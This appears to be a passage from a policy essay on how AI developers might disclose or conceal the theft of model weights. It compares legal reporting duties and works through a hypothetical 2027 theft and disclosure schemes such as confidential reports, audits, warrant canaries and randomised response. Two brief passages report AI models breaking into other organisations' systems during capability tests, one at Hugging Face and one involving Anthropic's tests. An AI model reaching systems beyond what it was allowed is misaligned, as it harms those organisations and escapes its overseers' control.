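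OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed the chapter that contains this promise. Meta refused to sign, so it could more easily argue that a theft with no visible victims is not a serious incident under the Act, though it would still have to protect its most capable models against theft. Officials who receive a report must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information.

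The broadest US duty to report incidents has not yet taken effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way six weeks later, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

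CIRCIA would require companies to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, which could be well before they are sure. A substantial loss of confidentiality is enough, so the theft of a leading model's weights should qualify even if nobody is hurt. The rule covers 16 sectors, including information technology. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would reach about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Businesses have complained about that breadth, and the final text will determine which AI developers it covers. The Act exempts reports from federal freedom of information requests.

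The table compares the duties as they would apply to a theft of weights.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | A material theft at a listed company | Four business days after finding it material | The public | None |
| California's SB 53 | A theft that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery (24 hours if lives are at risk) | Office of Emergency Services (another authority in emergencies) | Exempt from the state's public records law |
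| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Probably the same as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | State records law protects trade secrets and security details |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious breach, including theft of weights, for signatories | Five days | AI Office | Officials must protect confidential information |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Probably any substantial theft at a covered company | 72 hours after reasonable belief | CISA | Exempt from federal freedom of information requests |

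All of these rules except Item 1.05 let a developer keep refusing to answer the public. But they increase the number of people who know about an incident, so the developer can no longer truthfully say that it has told nobody, and MI5 got into trouble for a similar claim.

### Why data protection law may not reach weights

Most companies that announce a breach do so because someone took personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about such a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected, which effectively makes the breach public when there are a million of them. American states have similar laws, usually covering a person's name combined with something like a bank account or Social Security number.

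No number in a model's weights belongs to a particular customer, so if a thief takes only the weights, there may be no customer to notify.

European regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights can nevertheless contain personal data. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, and users can occasionally get them to reproduce someone's phone number or address. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, decided that this depends on the model. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training material, deliberately or by accident.

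Someone who steals a model's weights can search for memorised text indefinitely, without the filters and usage limits that paying customers face. A developer that considered its model anonymous while it controlled access might therefore have to reconsider after a theft. Even if it then told the regulator, it could struggle to identify whom to warn. American breach laws are less likely to apply because they mostly concern specific records.

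If the same intruder also copies customers' conversations, the developer has to notify people about the conversations, and they will ask about the weights. The developer can choose to discuss only the conversations, but it will then be refusing to discuss the weights just after confirming a break-in.

### Statements that mislead

American courts treat silence more leniently than half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company does not break the main rule against securities fraud by staying completely silent, even about something it had a duty to disclose. The SEC can still punish the failure to disclose. A company does break the fraud rule if it makes a statement that leaves out enough to mislead investors. The court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

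Four companies got into trouble for the second kind of answer. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to software from SolarWinds, an American firm whose products thousands of organisations used. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies that the hackers had probably broken into:

| Company | What it knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors | Penalty |
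|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Intruders had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data | Such attacks were a hypothetical risk | $4 million |
| Avaya | They had reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage, as well as emails | They had reached a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
| Check Point | They had broken in | Generic descriptions of break-ins and their risks | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | They had taken source code and reached many encrypted credentials | There had been a breach, with no account of what the code was or how many credentials they reached | $990,000 |

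The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The Unisys case is the clearest warning to a developer whose share prospectus says hackers "could" gain access to information about its models when the developer knows they already have. Avaya's mistake is like listing what an intruder reached but leaving out that they also reached the model weights.

The Check Point settlement is harder to reconcile with an NCND policy, because the SEC objected to the kind of generic wording that such a policy relies on. A developer could reduce the conflict with wording that is true whether or not a theft has occurred. It could say that intruders have breached its systems, that they may have taken or may yet take its most valuable information, and that it does not discuss individual incidents. This works only if the developer adopts the wording before it has a theft to hide. Even then, the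 SEC might object to "may have" if the developer knew whether intruders had taken the information.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the settlements. They accused the agency of using hindsight to punish the victims of a crime for leaving out details that investors did not need. In July 2024, a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, had already dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself, including claims about the company's risk warnings and its first announcement of the attack. He found that the warnings had been specific enough and that SolarWinds had not needed to update them after two earlier incidents.

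He let one claim continue, the SEC's claim that a page on SolarWinds' website greatly overstated the strength of its passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and said that this did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The outcome makes a new SEC case over cautious boilerplate less likely for now, but it did not overturn the four settlements, and shareholders can still sue.

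A private developer has to be truthful too. The rule against securities fraud covers private sales of shares, such as the March 2026 funding round in which, according to La Región, OpenAI raised about $110 billion. California's SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. A framework has to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights. After a theft, that explanation could become as much of a problem as SolarWinds' web page, and taking it down would attract attention.

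### One theft at two developers

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 two developers each discover that an intruder has copied the weights of their newest model and nothing else. One developer is listed in the United States and the other is private. Both sell their models in California, New York and the EU, have signed the Code of Practice, and have refused for years to say whether anyone has stolen their weights.

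Their first few days are the same. If CIRCIA is in force and covers them, each must tell CISA by Thursday. Each must also tell the AI Office in Brussels by Saturday. Neither has to tell California, because nobody has been hurt, and they probably don't have to tell New York either. Their lawyers conclude that the weights contain no personal data that anyone could realistically extract. When a reporter calls on Wednesday, both press offices give their usual refusal, which is legal.

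On 8 March the listed developer concludes that the theft is material. It has until Friday 12 March to publish a Form 8-K, unless the Attorney General agrees to a delay. If it gets every extension, it could wait until 10 July. Until it discloses the theft, it has to stop anyone who knows about it from trading its shares. At Anthropic, staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal. Hundreds of employees could therefore infer from a sudden ban on sales that something had happened, which is a reason to schedule regular bans in advance.

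If the listed developer gets no delay and files on the Friday, its customers, its rivals and the thief will all learn that it knows about the theft. It can still refuse to name the culprit or explain how the intruder got in. But if an earlier document described theft as only a possibility, a shareholder's lawyer can now use that document as evidence, and will want to know when the company found out.

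The private developer gives the same refusal on 12 March as on 3 March, which on its own reveals nothing new. Its difficulties begin in April, when it tries to raise money and a prospective investor asks it to promise in the contract that it knows of no serious security incident. If it signs, it commits fraud. If it refuses, the investor will guess why, unless the developer has refused to make that promise in every earlier funding round. It could instead tell the investor in confidence, but then it has to trust one more outsider with the secret.

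In June, someone uses the private developer's stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer recognises its model in the attack. It now has 15 days to report to California, or 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if more lives are in imminent danger. New York's 72-hour deadline probably applies as well. None of these reports has to be public. The developer could lawfully keep telling reporters that it neither confirms nor denies the theft, although the police, the hospital and the patient's family would all have reason to ask about it.

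## Who needs to know, and can they be told without telling everyone?

Even when the law lets a developer hide a theft of model weights from the public, the developer may have good reason to tell some organisations. Intelligence agencies could look for the stolen copy, rival developers could check for the same intruders, and hospitals could prepare for attacks. None of them needs the full account, and the developer would prefer to keep all of it from the thief.

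### Reasons to keep a theft quiet

Security agencies advise organisations that discover a break-in not to alert the intruder. In a joint advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) and its counterparts in four other countries recommend collecting logs and other evidence first, then choosing fixes that won't reveal the discovery. American officials quoted by TechTarget explain that an intruder who finds out may hide their tracks or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

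Defenders may also learn by watching an intruder, which a press release would bring to an end. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), a manual for American federal agencies, describes how skilled defenders can divert an intruder into a decoy network and plant fake files and accounts there to study how the intruder works.

This argument applies only until the developer locks the intruder out, which will alert them anyway. Waiting can also increase the loss. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and a careful thief copies 100 gigabytes a day. If the developer notices on day five and watches for another week, the thief's share of the model grows from 25% to 60%. The developer would do better to stop the copying at once, even if that alerts the thief.

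A criminal investigation can last much longer than the break-in. Detectives may be tracing payments or looking for the computers that hold the stolen copy, and a suspect who reads about the theft can move the copy elsewhere. But investigations of foreign intelligence services can run for years without an arrest, so an ongoing investigation could justify silence indefinitely. The developer can reasonably ask the police which step an announcement would harm and when they expect to finish it.

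The thief may also want to sell the copy. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick list of possible motives, Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million. Banerjee doesn't discuss how an announcement would affect the price, but a buyer would want to know that the files were genuine. A buyer that thinks there is a 40% chance that a seller has a model worth $100 million should pay at most $40 million. Official confirmation of the theft would raise that figure, though it wouldn't prove that this seller had the copy.

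A buyer can often check whether stolen weights are genuine by running the model and comparing its output with that of the developer's public service. It can't do this with an unreleased model, and Banerjee thinks those are more valuable to steal, especially if they speed up AI research. He doubts that other stolen weights are worth much, partly because free models may be only a couple of months behind. The risk of helping a seller is therefore a good reason to stay silent about an unreleased model, but a fairly poor one for a model that anyone can already use.

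### Reasons to tell someone

The main argument for disclosure is that other people will have to deal with the consequences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights pose similar risks to openly released weights, but potentially without any of the safeguards. A thief also lacks a developer's legal, commercial and reputational reasons to be careful.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers should have to report model theft even if it has harmed nobody. They point out that California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. If developers only have to report incidents after mass casualties, their reports will mostly cover events that governments would have heard of anyway.

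Most defenders can arguably do little with the news that someone has stolen a particular model. A hospital that learns of the theft still doesn't know which of its computers to fix. A warning that attackers can now find flaws in a certain type of scanner would help it more, and a government agency could issue that warning without mentioning the theft. But the agency first has to know about the theft, which is a reason to tell the government even if nobody else is told.

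Defenders also need to be told quickly. OpenAI published its early findings about the Hugging Face break-in partly "to help defenders understand what happened", according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, argued that defenders facing such an attack need access to nearly equivalent AI tools "within hours or even minutes". He was making a case for open models, but the same time pressure applies to warnings.

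Rival developers may face the same attacker. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies can share information about attacks. Each developer would then see methods that intruders had tried on the others. Here too, the recipients need to know how the intruders got in, but not which company they attacked or whether they stole anything.

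Some victims won't know they are victims. Anthropic suspended its tests on 23 July 2026 because its models had got into other organisations' systems, and four days later it began contacting organisations that apparently did not know. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, adds that no law required Anthropic to search its records for such cases, and that the testing contractor Irregular would not say whether other developers had the same problem. If a theft of weights began at a shared supplier, that supplier's refusal to disclose it could leave several developers exposed.

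The public also has an interest, because it has to take a developer's security largely on trust. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly publish everything about their defences, but warns that one security team's peculiar view could have consequences far beyond the company. Outsiders who try to check a company's security are left to interpret the wording of its commitments. For example, the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* examines whether employees of Anthropic's cloud providers count as "insiders", a group against which Anthropic promised less protection. It concludes that they don't, which would make Anthropic's promise harder to keep.

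Incident reports give outsiders better evidence to debate. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues note in *Incident reporting for AI safety* that many other fields already use them to expose faulty systems and get them improved or shut down. But a company's own account may leave much in dispute. After the Hugging Face break-in, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that talk of an AI acting on its own deflected criticism from OpenAI, whose staff had chosen to switch off safeguards, WTOP News reports. Some readers decided the incident was a marketing stunt, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. If people can dismiss an embarrassing admission as an advertisement, a short statement that a theft has occurred and the company has dealt with it is unlikely to satisfy them.

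Disclosure can also hurt the wrong companies. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A developer that announces a theft has at least shown that it can detect one, while a rival with worse monitoring may have had its weights stolen without noticing and look safer as a result.

### The first days and the later months

The case for public silence is strong in the first days. The intruder may still be inside the developer's systems, and the developer knows so little that anything it publishes may need correcting, as Fireworks found. These reasons don't justify a delay in telling the government, which may be able to help while the copy is still moving between computers.

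After a few months, the developer has usually blocked the route the thief used and collected its evidence, so an announcement does it less harm. The announcement is also more useful to the public, because the developer can explain what went wrong. It could still alert a thief who has gone quiet, or help them sell an unreleased model, but both risks shrink as newer models overtake the stolen one.

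Elapsed time is a poor guide to when this change has happened, because developers might take anywhere from an afternoon to several months to lock out an intruder. A better rule would be to keep quiet until the intruder has no access and investigators have finished any step that publicity would ruin, with a final deadline so that the investigation can't delay disclosure indefinitely.

Arnold and Llerena propose a similar division for reports to governments. If a full report would interfere with the response, the developer could send a bare notice at first and provide the details after resolving the incident, or sooner if officials asked for them.

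Developers would have to agree all this before an incident. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing incident response plans don't fit the particular risks of frontier AI. It recommends standard playbooks for developers, their customers and regulators, tested in exercises, to settle questions such as when to cut off access to a model or return to an earlier version. Neither step would disable a stolen copy, so a playbook for weight theft would need to focus more on whom to contact.

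### Telling a government in confidence

A confidential report is the simplest way to inform some people and not others. The developer tells an agency what happened, and the public doesn't find out unless someone talks. The agency can then investigate, warn possible targets or look for the copy.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a more demanding version, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate the emergency response, examine the model and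 require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

Weight theft would fit this definition well. Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't use its model to attack power stations because it blocks such requests and bans the people who make them. Once someone has a copy without those controls, the claim is much weaker, even if no one has used the copy.

An agency that can order repairs can also protect the victim's rivals without naming the victim. If it sends the same instruction to ten developers at the same time, the nine that weren't attacked learn that there has probably been an incident, but they can only guess which of the others was the victim. The thief may learn more, because if the instruction closes an obscure gap that only one group of intruders has used, that group will suspect it has been found. The agency could hide the important repair among a dozen routine ones,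 or hold it until the next regular update if the repair can wait.

Governments can share information with developers in return. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers don't have access to classified intelligence about threats. An agency might recognise the intruder's methods from another case and know that the developer should look for a second way in.

A report can also reach more people than the developer intended. Arnold and Llerena want states to pass important information to the federal government, and they favour sharing selected information with close allies. They note that the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements. Wider sharing makes a report more useful, but it also makes a leak more likely. In the earlier example, 50 people who each had a 1% chance of talking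 in a year created a 40% chance of a leak. Adding 100 equally discreet officials raises that to 78%.

The developer must also send the report by a route that the intruder can't read. CISA advises agencies to prepare "out-of-band" communications, which are separate from their ordinary network. A phone call or a meeting is safer than email, because intruders who have got into the developer's email can also read what it sends CISA about the theft.

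### Telling rivals through an industry body

An industry body like the one *AI Integrity* proposes would receive a description of an attack and send out a warning without the victim's name. The warning could include the internet addresses the intruder used or a description of their habits, such as how they disguise large transfers of data. CISA distinguishes between these two kinds of detail. Addresses are easy to block, but intruders often change them between targets, so a description of habits stays useful for longer.

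Habits are also safer to share in one respect, because developers can watch for them without alerting the attacker, whereas the owner of an address will notice if nine developers block it on the same day. But a detailed description of a habit can identify the victim, for example if it mentions software that only one developer uses. Rivals' engineers know one another's systems well enough to spot such clues.

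Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely a warning may be shared. "Red" information is for the named recipients only, "amber" may go to those in their organisations who need it, "green" may circulate among other defenders, and "clear", the label on CISA's own manual, may go to anyone. But the labels depend on good faith, and a competitor has an obvious reason to leak a red warning. The industry body can reduce the temptation by accepting reports of failed as well as successful attacks and not telling recipients which kind prompted each warning. A warning then reveals only that someone was attacked, which recipients already knew.

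### What an auditor could say

People who don't trust a developer might trust an outside auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Whether such an assessment could reveal a theft depends on the question the auditor answers.

METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is an example of a common type of audit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described one of its computing platforms, and an independent auditor examined it against published criteria as of 1 August 2025. This type of audit covers the design of an organisation's defences on one day. A developer could obtain one the week after a theft if it had repaired the damage, so the audit gives customers some reassurance about future security without covering past incidents.

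If the auditor instead certified each year that nobody had stolen the weights, it would have to stop after a theft, and everyone would understand why. A better statement would be true whether or not there had been a theft, such as "This developer has told the authorities about every theft of weights it knows of, if there have been any." The judge in the Montgomery case did something similar when he accepted one of two explanations from the IRS without saying which.

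Suppose that 50 of 1,000 developers know of a theft, and ten of those have told nobody. The auditor examines all 1,000 and catches eight of the ten. If it withholds its statement from those eight, the other 992 receive one, and only two of them are hiding an unreported theft. The statement therefore lowers the chance of an unreported theft from 1% to 0.2%, but it lowers the chance of any theft only from 5% to 4.2%. Readers can infer that the authorities probably know of any theft, but they learn little about whether one happened.

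The eight developers without a statement would attract suspicion. The auditor could avoid this by telling them privately, early enough for them to make their reports before the statements were due.

All this requires an auditor who checks the records instead of asking staff what they remember. The watchdog that inspected MI5 found the right answer in a file but later dropped it. An auditor paid by the developer has another reason to accept a convenient explanation, and even an honest auditor can't report a theft that left no trace.

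### Publishing after a fixed delay

A developer could promise to reveal every theft a year after discovering it, and refuse to comment on anything more recent.

The promise would limit how much suspicion builds up. In the earlier example of quarterly calls, with a 1% chance of discovering a theft each quarter, suspicion of a developer that always refused to comment reached 11.4% after three years. If people believed the developer's promise to publish after a year, they could rule out any undisclosed theft discovered before the last four quarters, so suspicion would never rise above about 3.9%.

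The thief also benefits. Someone who copied the weights two years ago and has read nothing about the theft can conclude that the developer did not notice it in the first year. A longer delay would keep the thief uncertain for longer, but it would also make everyone else wait longer.

If the police ask for more time when the year is up, the developer can't announce an extension without confirming the theft. It could write an exception into the promise beforehand ("unless a court or the police ask us to wait"), but its silence about older periods would then be less reassuring.

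There is also little to stop a developer from quietly breaking the promise. Researchers who find a flaw in software may give the company time to fix it before they publish. In *Entries Tagged "disclosure"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) repeats his 2007 argument that this works only as long as "full disclosure is the threat", since companies would otherwise have little reason to hurry. A developer that holds the only account of a theft faces no such threat, but it could create one by giving the auditor a sealed report and permission to publish it on the due date.

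American rules give a listed company days rather than months to disclose a theft it considers material, so it cannot rely on a delay of this kind.

### Publishing on a timetable

If a developer publishes security statements only on fixed dates, such as the first day of every quarter, nobody can infer from the timing of a statement that an incident has occurred. Arnold and Llerena, citing METR among others, say that a regular timetable for reports on unreleased models also removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch.

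The timetable doesn't hide what the statements contain. If eight statements in a row report no thefts and the ninth omits that sentence, readers will infer that there was a theft. The developer could solve this by keeping the timetable but delaying the contents, so that each statement covers the quarter that ended a year earlier. A theft discovered on 3 February 2027 would then appear on 1 April 2028, along with anything else discovered between January and March 2027. Readers would learn the quarter in which the developer discovered the theft, but not the day.

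Between those dates, the developer must refuse every question, including those about false rumours. A late statement would arouse suspicion, so somebody must be able to publish it on time even when the lawyers are busy with a break-in.

### Adding up several companies' thefts

Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that governments get the information without punishing the companies that looked hardest for problems. An industry body could collect the number of thefts from each of ten developers and publish only the total. Policymakers could then see whether theft was becoming more common.

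With so few companies and such rare events, however, a thief can learn a lot from the total. Suppose a thief has robbed one of the ten companies and thinks there is an even chance that it noticed, while each of the other nine has a 2.5% chance of having noticed a separate theft. If the published total is zero and everyone has reported honestly, the thief knows that nobody has noticed. If the total is one, the thief's estimated chance of having been noticed rises to 81%. Developers with nothing to report can also deny that they were the one, as they could with California's annual summary.

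The body could suppress small numbers, as many statistical offices do, and publish "fewer than three" instead of zero, one or two. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of reporting a theft in a given year, it would publish "fewer than three" about 99% of the time. This would protect the secret, but the public would learn almost nothing. Pooling works better for common events, such as attempts to trick employees into giving up their passwords.

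Developers that don't trust the body with their individual numbers can calculate the total without its help. Suppose three of them, A, B and C, have had zero, one and zero thefts. A picks a secret random number, 6,417, adds its zero and passes the result to B. B adds one and passes 6,418 to C, which adds zero and returns it to A. A subtracts 6,417 and announces a total of one. Nobody has seen anyone else's figure, although A and C could work out B's by comparing the number B received with the number it passed on. The method can't stop a developer from lying about its number, though an auditor might.

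### Counts in bands

American companies that receive secret national security demands for their customers' data already publish deliberately vague numbers. A 2015 law, the USA FREEDOM Act, lets them choose between several formats. In one, a company reports its total for the year in bands of 100, so a company that received no demands and one that received 99 would both report 0–99. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish more exact figures, and lost its appeal in 2023.

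The lowest band, "0–99", includes zero, so reporting it doesn't by itself confirm or deny that a company has received a demand. But a company that has never received one isn't under any order to keep quiet, and can say "none". If most such companies do, the ones that report "0–99" have probably received at least one. The law doesn't prevent this familiar unravelling.

Weight thefts are also too rare for reporting in bands to work well. No developer is likely to suffer 100 in a year, so "0–99" would always be true and uninformative. Narrower bands don't help much. A developer could report "zero or one" without revealing a single theft, but reporting "two or three" would confirm that it had suffered at least two.

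Bands suit a count that includes both successful and failed attacks. A developer might report 100 to 199 serious attempts to reach its weights, for example. Governments would learn how hard attackers were trying, but not whether any had succeeded. But if the developer moved up a band, someone who already knew of 199 attempts would learn that there had been at least one more.

### Warrant canaries

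A warrant canary is a statement that a company publishes regularly until it stops being true. The name comes from the canaries miners carried underground, which would collapse before gas overcame the miners. A company might write "we have never received a secret demand for user data" in each report, then leave the sentence out if it receives such a demand along with an order not to discuss it. The theory, which American courts have not properly tested, is that a government can forbid a company to speak but may not be able to force it to lie.

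Reddit included such a sentence in its report for 2014 and omitted it from the next one. When users asked why, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been advised not to say anything "one way or the other". His refusal to comment could hide little, because users could already guess the answer from the missing sentence.

A canary for stolen weights would be the opposite of an NCND policy. It would work like the answers of the first developer in the three-year example, who said "no" until it couldn't. Everyone, including the thief, would see the signal at once. The signal would also be less useful than an announcement, because it wouldn't explain what was stolen, when or by whom. A developer that wants the public to know about a theft can usually announce it. If the Attorney General has delayed the developer's announcement for security reasons, removing the canary would defeat the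 purpose of the delay.

A missing canary can also be a false alarm, because companies sometimes drop the sentence when a lawyer becomes cautious or somebody forgets to update a page. If the chance of discovering a theft in a given quarter is 1%, and 2% of developers that haven't discovered one drop the sentence anyway, then a missing canary means a 34% chance of a theft, which is high enough to hurt the developer but too uncertain for anyone else to act on.

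A private canary might be more practical. Every Monday, a developer could confirm to an agency, through a separate channel, that its security team still controlled the systems holding its weights. If the message did not arrive, the agency would phone the developer. The public would not see the messages or know when one was missing, but an intruder who had found the channel could keep sending them.

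### Answering at random

Statisticians can ask people embarrassing questions without learning any individual's answer. Stanley Warner described the method in his 1965 paper *Randomized Response*. The interviewee spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. Suppose it lands on "I belong to the group" 75% of the time and on "I do not belong to the group" the other 25%. The interviewee says only whether the statement it landed on is true.

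Someone who belongs to the group therefore says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who doesn't says "yes" 25% of the time. If 1,000 people take part and none of them belongs, about 250 will say "yes". If all of them belong, about 750 will. A count of 275 is one-twentieth of the way from 250 to 750, so the best estimate is that 5% belong. In general, if y is the share of people who say "yes", then:

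Estimated share in the group = (y − 0.25) / 0.5

Now suppose an AI developer answers the question "Has anyone stolen your weights?" in the same way, and observers start with a prior of 5%. Using Bayes' rule:

P(theft | "yes") = (0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 13.6%

P(theft | "no") = (0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.75) = 1.7%

Either answer leaves room for doubt, as the developer wanted, but creating that doubt means the developer has a one-in-four chance of saying "yes" when nothing has happened. In the earlier example, where a theft would take $10 billion off the company's value, a "yes" raises the expected loss that investors deduct from $500 million to about $1.36 billion. Investors would act on a 13.6% suspicion within minutes, whereas a survey respondent suffers little from one because nobody intends to act on it.

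The method also needs many respondents. With 1,000, the estimate of 5% would typically be off by about 2.8 percentage points. With ten developers, the typical error is about 28 points. The ten would give an average of 2.5 "yes" answers if none had suffered a theft and three if one had, a difference too small to detect. Reducing the typical error to one point would take about 8,000 developers.

A random answer also doesn't protect the developer from the thief, who already knows about the theft. If the developer's answer depends on whether it has noticed the theft, and the thief thinks there is an even chance that it has, a "yes" raises the thief's estimate to 75% and a "no" lowers it to 25%. As with randomised refusals, the developer would also have to spin once and keep to the result, because four "yes" answers from separate spins would raise the public's estimate from 5% to 81%.

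The law is a further obstacle. If a listed developer announced a theft that had not happened, it would be misstating something investors consider important. The rule against securities fraud covers false bad news as well as false good news, and the shareholders who sued Basic had sold too cheaply. Knowingly giving a federal agency false information about a material matter is a crime, so the developer couldn't use a random "yes" in a report to CISA either.

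Warner's own wording avoids an outright lie because the interviewee truthfully says whether a randomly chosen statement is correct. A developer that published the rules beforehand could argue that it had misled nobody, but that argument relies on every investor having read them before seeing the headline, and courts can punish half-truths too. A listed developer that had suffered a material theft would have to announce it plainly, whichever statement the pointer selected.

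### Comparing the methods

The table assumes that a theft has happened and that the developer has noticed.

| Method | Who learns something useful | How well it keeps the theft secret | Whom people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to government | Officials, and anyone they warn | Well, unless someone leaks it | Officials to keep the secret and act on it |
| Warning through an industry body | Rival developers | Fairly well, if the details don't identify the victim | The body and every rival that receives the warning |
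| Auditor's conditional statement | Customers and the public, who learn that the authorities know of any theft | Very well, if every developer gets the same statement | The auditor, and the records it sees |
| Publication after a fixed delay | Everyone, later | Fully until the date, then not at all | The developer, or whoever holds the sealed report |
| Statements on a timetable | Everyone, on set dates | Hides the timing, but the contents only if combined with a delay | The developer to publish on time and stay silent in between |
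| Pooled totals | Policymakers | Poorly when there are few companies and few thefts | Every company to report honestly |
| Counts in bands | Policymakers, if the events are common | Well, unless companies with none say so | The developer to count honestly |
| Public warrant canary | Everyone, including the thief | Hardly at all | The developer to update it, and to remove it only for the right reason |
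| Randomised response | Researchers surveying thousands of companies | Partly, at the cost of false alarms | The developer not to spin again |

A confidential report and an auditor's statement work well together, because the report informs the people who can act and the statement assures everyone else that those people have been informed. Other combinations reveal more than either method alone. Suppose an industry body publishes a total of one theft among ten developers, six of them listed on American stock exchanges. From the total alone, each developer appears to have a 10% chance of being the victim. But if the theft was material and the deadline for announcing it has passed, the six listed companies' silence makes them unlikely victims, and the probability for each of the four private ones rises to about 25%. The body would do better to circulate descriptions of the attacks without publishing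 a total.
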